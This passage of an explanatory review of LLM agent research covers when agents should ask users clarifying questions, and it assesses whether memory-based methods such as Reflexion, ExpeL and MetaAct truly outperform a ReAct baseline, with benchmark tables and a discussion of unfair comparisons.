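Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is the success rate with full information. This assumes the user's answer would have supplied everything missing.

The estimate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Since J was always 0 in the runs with missing constraints, the rise equals the average of C · F. With F at about 76.5%, the agents must have asked in roughly 4% of the runs (3.2 ÷ 76.5), assuming those runs involved tasks of average difficulty. An agent without a goal soon notices that it doesn't know what to produce, but one that hasn't been told of a prohibition can finish the job without noticing anything, so it has no reason to ask.

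Asking more questions does not necessarily help an agent meet hidden requirements. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tested shopping agents on 662 tasks in which some requirements are in the request, some depend on who the customer is, and some emerge only through questions. GPT-5.4 asked a question in every task, nearly always at the start. Claude Opus, Kimi and MiniMax models searched 15 to 17 times per task and asked questions in only 10% to 20% of tasks, usually in the second half of the task. The early questions did not help the GPT models do better on the hidden requirements. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the request, but only about 70% of the others.

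Prompting alone may not fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with instructions to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a model with two rewards instead. One depends on whether the request was really ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how much the user's reply helps:

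gain = log p(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log p(correct answer | conversation without it)

A vague question tends to get a reply that hardly changes the probability of the correct answer, so it earns little.

Models also neglect whole subjects. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) tested agents that interview users about software they want built. With ordinary prompting, the agents uncovered less than 1% of the users' unstated wishes about visual style. An agent with a structured guide to what to ask about uncovered 55% of them, along with 64% of those about content and 74% of those about interaction. Like the long template for programmers, the guide covers conditions that would otherwise not come up.

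### The cost of a question and the cost of a guess

Some information is available without a question. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a user's phone, separates details that an agent can infer from the user's past activity from details that only the user can supply, such as what is special about the present occasion. An agent that asks about a habit it could have looked up wastes the user's time, and one that relies on habit for a special occasion may get it wrong. (Preferences learned from earlier sessions are a form of experience, which plain ReAct does not keep.)

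*Asking What Matters* (2026) studied the questions agents ask before they begin a software task and found that surplus questions can take up the user's effort without improving the result, partly because they add irrelevant or unusable information to the context. Users also can't always answer. On TiGanEval, the user doesn't know the missing requirement, so the agent has to find it in the project.

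A simple rule combines these considerations. Let w be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, q the chance that the user's answer prevents the mistake, and c the cost of interrupting the user. Then asking is worthwhile if

q · w · L > c

Suppose the agent has found a €290 hotel some distance from the conference, and there is a 30% chance that the user would find it too far away. Asking the user would prevent the mistake 90% of the time. If the booking is non-refundable, asking saves an expected 0.9 × 0.3 × €290, or about €78, which is easily worth a short interruption. If cancellation is free and a wrong booking causes only €10 worth of trouble, asking saves an expected €2.70, so the agent may as well book the hotel and mention the distance.

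The cost c grows when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this with purchasing tasks. Each agent must choose the cheapest supplier that can deliver by a deadline, but nobody has told it the deadline. It can search documents that may not contain the deadline, or ask the person, who may be busy. It can also do work that doesn't depend on the deadline, such as calculating each supplier's total cost, so it doesn't have to stop while it waits for an answer.

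According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), HiL-Bench penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should.

The agent can estimate w only for a condition it has thought of, and better estimates of the rule's terms will not remove this limitation. If the agent never considers that a file might be off limits, it will assign no risk to opening it and have no reason to ask. Huang, Li and colleagues therefore advise users to state which operations and data are permitted before describing the result they want, since agents seldom ask about permissions.

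## ReAct as the baseline for agents that learn from experience

A plain ReAct agent keeps no memory of earlier tasks. If it books a hotel far from a conference and the user complains, that complaint won't be in its context the next time. Many researchers have built agents that keep records of past tasks, and they usually report how much better their agent performs than ReAct.

### What the comparison isolates

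Suppose two agents have the same model, tools, prompt and loop, but only one can read a store of experience, E. At each step, one agent chooses its action from π(a | c) and the other from π(a | E, c), where c is the context of the current attempt. The difference between their success rates,

gain = P(success with E) − P(success without E)

is the value of that experience for that model on those tasks.

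An agent that learns from experience normally runs a ReAct loop too, so "our method beats ReAct" usually means that ReAct with past records beat ReAct without them. A large gain therefore does not mean that ReAct is a poor way to run an agent.

With experience, an agent can know about a hidden precondition before it runs into the error. It can also know which search terms work on a particular site, or recall a preference that the user mentioned weeks ago and did not repeat. Experience helps less when the agent checks a stated requirement, because the wording is already in the prompt, though it may still help the agent find something worth checking or remember a check it tends to skip.

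The Verify-Backtrack Loop also beats ReAct, but it deletes its notes when a task ends, so its lead does not come from learning from earlier tasks.

### Retrying the same task

The best-known early method gives the agent another try. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had a ReAct agent attempt a task, scored the attempt, and asked a language model to write a short reflection on what went wrong. The agent then started the same task again with the reflection in its context:

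memory for the next attempt = memory so far + reflection(trajectory, score)

The memory usually held only the last one to three reflections, to save space.

In ALFWorld, the game reports when a task is complete but not when an attempt has become hopeless. Shinn and colleagues therefore ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. The agent then wrote a reflection and the game restarted. With GPT-3, the agent completed 130 of 134 games over 12 rounds of attempts.

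The ReAct baseline could also start over, but without reflections. It stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points behind. Since both agents could retry, the gap shows what the reflections added beyond retrying. Some of that benefit was limited to a single household, though, because an agent that had searched some of the cupboards in one attempt could search the others in the next.

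On HotpotQA, the agent learned after each attempt whether its answer matched the official one, and could keep trying until it failed three times in a row. A person with a real question has no answer key with which to give the agent this feedback. In a related test of reasoning without search, reflections improved results by 8 points more than showing the model its previous attempt did.

Reflexion requires a task that the agent can restart. Games and programming tests are easy to restart, but an agent that books non-refundable hotels would lose money on every wrong booking.

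### Carrying lessons to new tasks

The agent in *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) can retry its training tasks but gets only one attempt at each test task.

During training, ExpeL uses ReAct with Reflexion and stores both failed and successful trajectories. GPT-4 then draws lessons by comparing a failure with a success on the same task and by identifying patterns shared by successes on different tasks. It keeps these lessons as a list of general rules and can add, edit, upvote or downvote a rule. Each new rule starts with a count of two. An upvote or an edit adds one, a downvote subtracts one, and ExpeL deletes a rule when its count reaches zero. Even a successful attempt can contain poor decisions and lead to a bad rule, which later downvotes can remove.

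At test time, the agent reads the whole list. The software also finds the successful trajectories whose tasks most resemble the new one and uses them as the worked examples in the prompt.

ExpeL therefore changes two parts of the ReAct prompt at once, the examples and the rules. Verma and colleagues found that ALFWorld results depend heavily on whether the examples match the task, so better examples could produce a gain even if the rules were useless.

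Later methods differ mainly in what they store and when the agent reads it.

| Method | What it keeps | When the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion (2023) | Reflections on failed attempts | The next attempt at the same task |
| ExpeL (2023) | General rules and successful trajectories | From the start of a new task |
| Agent Workflow Memory (2024) | Reusable workflows drawn from trajectories | In later tasks |
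| ReasoningBank (2025) | Strategies drawn from trajectories | From the start of a new task |
| ACE (2026) | A task context that changes as experience accumulates | In later tasks |
| AdaMEM (2026) | Successful trajectories | At any step, as a newly written strategy |

ACE stands for agentic context engineering. AdaMEM stores whole trajectories instead of finished advice. When the agent requests help partway through a task, the software finds similar past situations, and the model writes a short strategy from them.

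### Four environments, one model

The MetaAct study by Zhao, Wang and colleagues compares many of these methods. Every agent in the main comparison used DeepSeek-V4-flash, with the same planning prompt and step limit. The environments were ALFWorld (134 tasks), ScienceWorld (60), the crafting game TextCraft (60) and WebShop (100). The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | WebShop |
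|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 79.9 | 16.7 | 61.7 | 18.0 |
| ReAct | 85.1 | 5.0 | 66.7 | 12.0 |
| ReAct with three runs per task | 85.1 | 15.0 | 85.0 | 9.0 |
| Reflexion, up to three attempts | 95.5 | 21.7 | 75.0 | 21.0 |
| ACE | 92.5 | 11.7 | 66.7 | 17.0 |
| DC | 94.8 | 18.3 | 61.7 | 18.0 |
| RPMS | 94.0 | 16.7 | 75.0 | 29.0 |
| SkillRL-SB | 88.8 | 23.3 | 83.3 | 29.0 |
| AutoGen | 88.8 | 26.7 | 98.3 | 10.0 |
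| MetaAct | 95.5 | 36.7 | 95.0 | 27.0 |

ACE, DC, RPMS and SkillRL-SB all reuse experience from other tasks. Together they beat ReAct in 14 of 16 comparisons, tied once and lost once. This is good evidence that experience often helps, but many of the individual gains are small. For example, ACE solved 7 ScienceWorld tasks to ReAct's 3 and 17 WebShop tasks to ReAct's 12, and either difference could be due to chance.

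ReAct was also an unusually weak baseline in two of the environments, ScienceWorld and WebShop. In both, the Act-only agent, which writes no thoughts and doesn't learn from experience, did better than ReAct and slightly better than ACE. A comparison of only ReAct and ACE would show ACE ahead in both. AutoGen, which divides the work among several agents instead of learning from past tasks, came first on TextCraft and second on ScienceWorld.

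WebShop is the most relevant test for stated requirements, because the request contains nearly everything the scoring program checks. Reflexion raised the success rate there from 12% to 21%, and RPMS and SkillRL-SB reached 29%, so experience can help even when the conditions are in the prompt. ReAct's average score was 21.7, so its failed attempts averaged only about 11 points, compared with about 48 for the Act-only agent's failures. A purchase that meets some of the conditions usually earns partial credit, so many ReAct attempts probably ended without any purchase. An agent could therefore gain a lot just by learning to buy something within the 15-step limit, which suggests that experience did not help mainly by improving the checks.

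### When experience makes an agent worse

Zhang and colleagues tested AdaMEM against ReasoningBank and Synapse, which shows the agent a complete past trajectory. Every agent used ReAct, and all the memories came from the same pool of successful attempts. The first two columns give success rates on ALFWorld in familiar and new room layouts, and the third gives the average WebShop score.

| Memory | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | WebShop |
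|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 46.8 | 71.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 49.3 | 51.2 | 68.6 |
| Synapse | 52.1 | 52.2 | 65.4 |
| AdaMEM | 54.0 | 58.2 | 74.2 |

All three memory methods helped in ALFWorld, but ReasoningBank and Synapse lowered the score in WebShop. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to timing, because both methods choose a memory at the start, when the agent has seen only the shop's home page, so the memory is often irrelevant. AdaMEM can wait until the agent is looking at search results. The WebShop model had also been trained on the site earlier, so it may have had less to gain from records of past purchases.

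Retrieving more memories does not always help either. In familiar ALFWorld layouts, retrieving 16 memories instead of one raised AdaMEM's success rate from 54.0% to 64.0% but lowered Synapse's from 52.1% to 47.8%. Sixteen full trajectories take up a lot of context, and most of their content is irrelevant to the current step.

In one AdaMEM experiment, the gain over plain ReAct clearly came from records of past experience rather than from extra thinking. The agent wrote a new strategy at every step. When it could draw on past trajectories, it succeeded in 65.5% of the ALFWorld games, compared with 45.2% for plain ReAct. When it had only the current situation to work from, it succeeded in 34.8%, and its strategies were often based on a misreading of the game's responses.

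*Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tests the older methods with GPT-4.1-mini. The agents started without training data or worked examples, went through the tasks in order, and could update their memories after each one. The table gives success rates in percent. PlanCraft is another crafting game. OCM is the paper's own method, which stores experience as program code describing the objects in the environment.

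| Method | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | PlanCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 20.8 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| Reflexion | 32.2 | 30.6 | 47.0 |
| ExpeL | 30.2 | 60.1 | 36.8 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 33.6 | 37.3 | 29.9 |
| OCM | 34.8 | 41.7 | 49.6 |

ExpeL succeeded twice as often as ReAct on ALFWorld but less often on PlanCraft, where Agent Workflow Memory did even worse. Both methods took about 13 steps per PlanCraft task, compared with 7 for ReAct. An average over several benchmarks can hide that a method helps on one and hurts on another.

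Raw records may not help an agent even when they contain information it needs. *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tacit-FLE, a benchmark in which an agent has to repair a simulated factory. The cause of the fault is hidden, but maintenance logs describe earlier incidents. One log might link a stoppage at machine B to a failure at machine A, and another might link a stoppage at machine C to a failure at B. An agent facing a stoppage at C should therefore inspect A as well as B.

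With GPT-5.6 Luna, ReAct repaired 39.3% of the small factories, 52.8% of the medium ones and 45.0% of the large ones. When it could retrieve the logs, it repaired the same share of small and medium factories but only 40.0% of the large ones. An agent that turned the logs into written rules repaired 64% to 67%. OntoAct, which also used software to check those rules against the factory's current state, repaired 79% to 90%. OntoAct's developers also designed the benchmark, so its tasks may suit their method, but comparing ReAct with and without the logs is still a fair test of whether raw logs help.

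### Lessons as text and lessons as guards

An agent may have the right lesson in its context and still not act on it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested this by giving an agent the same learned rules either as text or as guards.

Their main example comes from ScienceWorld. In some tasks, the agent has to "focus on" the thermometer before it focuses on the object it wants to measure. If it gets the order wrong, the attempt can end immediately. A written lesson can explain the order, but the wrong command is still available. A guard removes that command from the list of permitted actions until the agent has focused on the thermometer:

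permitted actions = {a : the environment offers a, and the guard allows a given the history}

MetaAct creates these guards from experience. A language model reads failed and successful attempts, picks one of six predefined kinds of rule, and fills in the details. For example, one kind enforces an order, and another blocks immediately repeating an action that changed nothing. Ordinary software then converts the rule into a guard, so the model never writes the code.

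A bad guard could block the right action, so the software first replays it on stored attempts. It accepts the guard only if all three of these conditions hold:

- it would have blocked at least one action in 30% or more of the failed attempts
- it would have blocked no more than 15% of the useful actions in successful or fairly successful attempts
- it would have blocked no more than 10% of all actions in successful attempts

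The replay needs no further calls to the model, but it needs examples of success. In an early WebShop experiment, the model saw only failures and wrote a rule that would have interfered with 61.4% of the successful attempts.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared text and guards using the same model, tasks, action limit and evidence for both. The table gives the share of attempts that broke a rule at least once.

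| Environment | No added rule | Rule as text | Rule as guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| WebShop | 40% | 39% | 1% |

On ScienceWorld, the text lowered the average score by 0.15 points, while the guards raised it by 10.15. On WebShop, the guards raised the average score by 8.01 points, and neither of two text versions clearly raised it.

The fall to 0% is less surprising than it looks because the researchers counted violations with the same guards that block them, so a working guard will almost always bring the count close to zero. The figure also covers only the rules about focusing. In a separate set of ScienceWorld runs, averaged over three repetitions, the full method had a violation rate of 16.7%. The rise in the score is better evidence because the score comes from the environment, not the guards. The 70% violation rate with written rules is also better evidence,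 and it shows that the text had no measurable effect on how often this agent broke the rules.

The pattern held for a second model but not clearly for a third. The table gives average ScienceWorld scores.

| Model | No added rule | Rule as text | Rule as guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 44.5 | 44.3 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.7 | 40.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8 | 30.9 | 36.7 |

For the small Qwen model, the difference between text and guards could be chance.

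A guard works better when it also shows the agent the rule it enforces. With GPT-4.1-mini, showing the rule at the moment of a violation raised the ScienceWorld score by 5.65 points, and blocking the action as well raised it by 8.63. Showing the rule without blocking the action was unreliable. After receiving the exact rule and two more tries, the agent complied in 35% of cases on ScienceWorld and 88% on WebShop.

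The agent in these tests differs from plain ReAct. It scored 44.5 on ScienceWorld without any added rule, whereas ReAct scored 27.5 in the main comparison. MetaAct scored 62.1 in that comparison but averaged 50.8 over three runs in another test. Guards can therefore explain only part of MetaAct's lead over ReAct. They explain none of its 10-point lead on ALFWorld, where the agent failed too rarely for the software to produce any guards.

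Guards also cover only some failures. MetaAct found acceptable guards for 10 of the 30 ScienceWorld task types. Most rejected candidates would not have blocked any action in the failed attempts, so the model had described the problem but not written a rule that caught it.

*OntoAct* contains a similar comparison in Mars, a survival game with altered rules. Lee and colleagues considered only resource requirements that both agents had learned correctly. The agent that stored them as text broke them in 20 of 107 commands, while OntoAct broke them in none of 136. OntoAct's model still proposed a forbidden action in 70 of 245 cases, and the software sent all 70 back for revision. OntoAct therefore avoided violations because the software caught the model's mistakes before they reached the game, not because the model was less prone to them.

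Learned rules can also be too strict. NeSyC, another method that checks actions against learned rules, attempted no repairs in any of the 104 Tacit-FLE tasks. In Mars, its rules blocked so many plans that the agent often just waited.

### Making a remembered rule stand out

Many lessons are too vague to become guards. For example, a user's preference for short emails would be hard to enforce in code. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied whether how software presents such a memory affects whether a model follows it.

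In each of the 20 scenarios, a user mentions a rule once, in passing, during a long history of conversations. In one, the user remarks that every public-facing part of a web service must limit how often people can call it. Much later, the user asks for a new password-reset function without mentioning the limit. The response passes only if it includes the limit anyway.

The researchers built a simple memory system that retrieves ten blocks of past conversation. It retrieved the block with the rule in all 20 scenarios, but the model failed to apply the rule in 13. In 12 of those failures, the user's exact words were in the model's context.

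They then added one model call that picks out any standing instructions from the retrieved notes and puts them in a labelled list at the top. The system still stored and retrieved the same material.

| Presentation | Rule applied, original test | Rule applied, hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| With a general summary | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| With standing instructions at the top | 94.7% | 78.9% |

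The general summary used the same extra call but did not help on the original test, so the gain there came from singling out the rules. On the hardest version, which includes distracting conversations on similar subjects, the summary alone produced much of the improvement. The test is small, and the unchanged system had scored 35% in another run. Still, a rise from 52.6% to 94.7% is too large for that kind of variation to explain.

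This finding is compatible with MetaAct, where written rules did nothing, because the two studies tested different problems. Liu, Li and colleagues took a rule buried in old conversations and made it visible to a model that then had to write a single response. The MetaAct agents already had the rule as an explicit instruction and had to follow it through a long series of actions. Displaying a rule prominently helps a model find it but does not make the model follow it at every step.

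Prohibitions may be especially hard to learn from experience. *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models a short experience, such as a tool that repeatedly fails, then unrelated conversation, then a situation where the experience mattered. Only the first response counted. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65.3% overall. The models were far better at learning to prefer something (75.0%) than to avoid something (17.6%), and adding a memory system did not consistently help. These models are older than the current generation, but the result suggests that guards are most useful for things an agent must not do.

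### Why the mix of tasks matters

A benchmark's average depends on how many of its tasks call for experience. Let u be the share of tasks with unstated requirements. The overall gain is then

gain = (1 − u) · gain on tasks with only stated requirements + u · gain on the other tasks

In an example with invented numbers, ReAct solves 80% of the tasks whose requirements are all stated and 10% of the others. Learning from experience raises the 10% to 50% and leaves the 80% unchanged.

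| Share of tasks with unstated requirements | ReAct | With experience | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 68% | 16 points |
| 10% | 73% | 77% | 4 points |

The agents are identical in both rows. Only the choice of tasks has changed, and with it the gain has fallen to a quarter.

Experience can also lower performance on tasks that don't need it, as happened with ReasoningBank and Synapse on WebShop. Suppose it lowers the 80% in the same example to 75%. The method still gains 13 points overall if 40% of tasks have unstated requirements, but loses half a point if only 10% do. It breaks even at about 11% (5 ÷ 45). A developer whose users write thorough instructions could therefore make an agent worse by adding a memory that did well on a benchmark.

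The effect also appears in published results. In the large Tacit-FLE factories, OntoAct succeeded on 90% of tasks and ReAct on 45%. On the 17 tasks that require linking incidents from different logs, the rates were 82.4% and 5.9%. On the other 23 tasks, they were 95.7% and 73.9%, a gap of about 22 points. If only a tenth of the tasks had required linking incidents, the same success rates would have given OntoAct an overall lead of about 27 points instead of 45.

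None of these studies reports separate results for tasks with stated requirements and tasks with unstated ones, so their averages cannot show how much of a gain came from each kind of task.

### What makes a comparison unfair

A comparison measures the value of experience only if the two agents are otherwise alike, and published comparisons often fall short of that.

The ReAct baseline may have a weak prompt. Yao and colleagues gave the original ALFWorld agent two worked examples, but the agents in *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* had none. In that paper, ReAct succeeded in 29.9% of games and ExpeL in 60.1%. ExpeL adds successful trajectories to its prompt as it goes, so some of the 30-point gap may come from having any examples at all, which a person could have supplied quickly.

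A tight step limit can also hurt ReAct, as it probably did in WebShop. Agents that have learned a shorter route have an advantage under such a limit, even if they judge products no better. This advantage matters when each step takes a lot of time or compute, but it is different from meeting more requirements.

Another common problem is that the learning agent gets more attempts than the ReAct baseline. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each independent try and can tell when it has succeeded, three tries give it an 87.5% chance without any learning. In the MetaAct study, Reflexion had up to three attempts and beat single-attempt ReAct on TextCraft, 75.0% to 66.7%, but ReAct with three runs per task reached 85.0%. On ScienceWorld, three runs closed most of the gap between ReAct and Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues avoided the problem in ALFWorld by letting their baseline retry too.

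Attempts and lessons both cost tokens. The table gives averages per task from the MetaAct study, in thousands.

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 40.2 | 43.9 | 49.8 | 32.6 |
| ReAct with three runs per task | 116.0 | 113.7 | 106.9 | 89.6 |
| Reflexion | 58.3 | 138.4 | 91.5 | 97.3 |
| ACE | 44.6 | 34.9 | 39.4 | 35.5 |
| MetaAct | 21.3 | 84.7 | 113.6 | 18.6 |

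Reflexion used about three times as many tokens as ReAct on ScienceWorld and WebShop, so part of its gain may come from the extra tokens. ACE used roughly as many as ReAct, which makes its smaller gains easier to interpret. Preparing the experience takes additional tokens. MetaAct used 487,000 to write rules for 23 types of ScienceWorld task, although it has to do this only once for each type.

The experience may also contain the answers to the test tasks. An agent that has already attempted a test task, or read a record of someone else solving it, can repeat the solution without learning anything general. ExpeL and AdaMEM draw their experience from separate training tasks, and the Tacit-FLE logs leave out repairs of the faults in the test. Reflexion deliberately retries the test task, so its results show how well an agent can correct a failed attempt, not how well it will do on a new task.

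Poor settings can also hurt the method that learns from experience. In the MetaAct tests on WebShop, the software deleted a written lesson after three uses unless at least half of the attempts that used it had succeeded. The agent's overall success rate was only 22%, so the rule removed useful lessons along with bad ones. The written lessons raised the score by 0.08 points with the rule and by 3.3 points without it.

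Researchers do not always run the ReAct baseline themselves. *MEMWM* (2026), which adds memory to a model that predicts the results of actions, reports that ReAct succeeds in 17.1% of ALFWorld tasks with Qwen2.5-7B and 19.3% with Qwen3-8B. Both figures come from an earlier study by other researchers, so differences in prompts, tasks or software could account for some of the gap between ReAct and the new method.

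Such differences can be large, as ReAct's ALFWorld results across studies show.

| Study | Model | ReAct success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | PaLM-540B | 48% to 71%, depending on the examples |
| Bhambri and colleagues | GPT-4 | 26.7% |
| Liu, Kang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 85.1% |
| Liu, Kang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 81.3% |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-flash | 85.1% |
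| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 46.8% |
| *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* | GPT-4.1-mini | 29.9% |
| *MEMWM* | Qwen3-8B | 19.3% |

Differences between the models do not fully explain the differences in scores. GPT-4 scored far below the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and the range for PaLM-540B comes from the examples alone. ExpeL's 60.1% is the best ALFWorld result in its comparison, but plain ReAct scored higher in three of the other rows. The success rate of an agent that learns from experience therefore means little without ReAct's score with the same model, prompt and limits.
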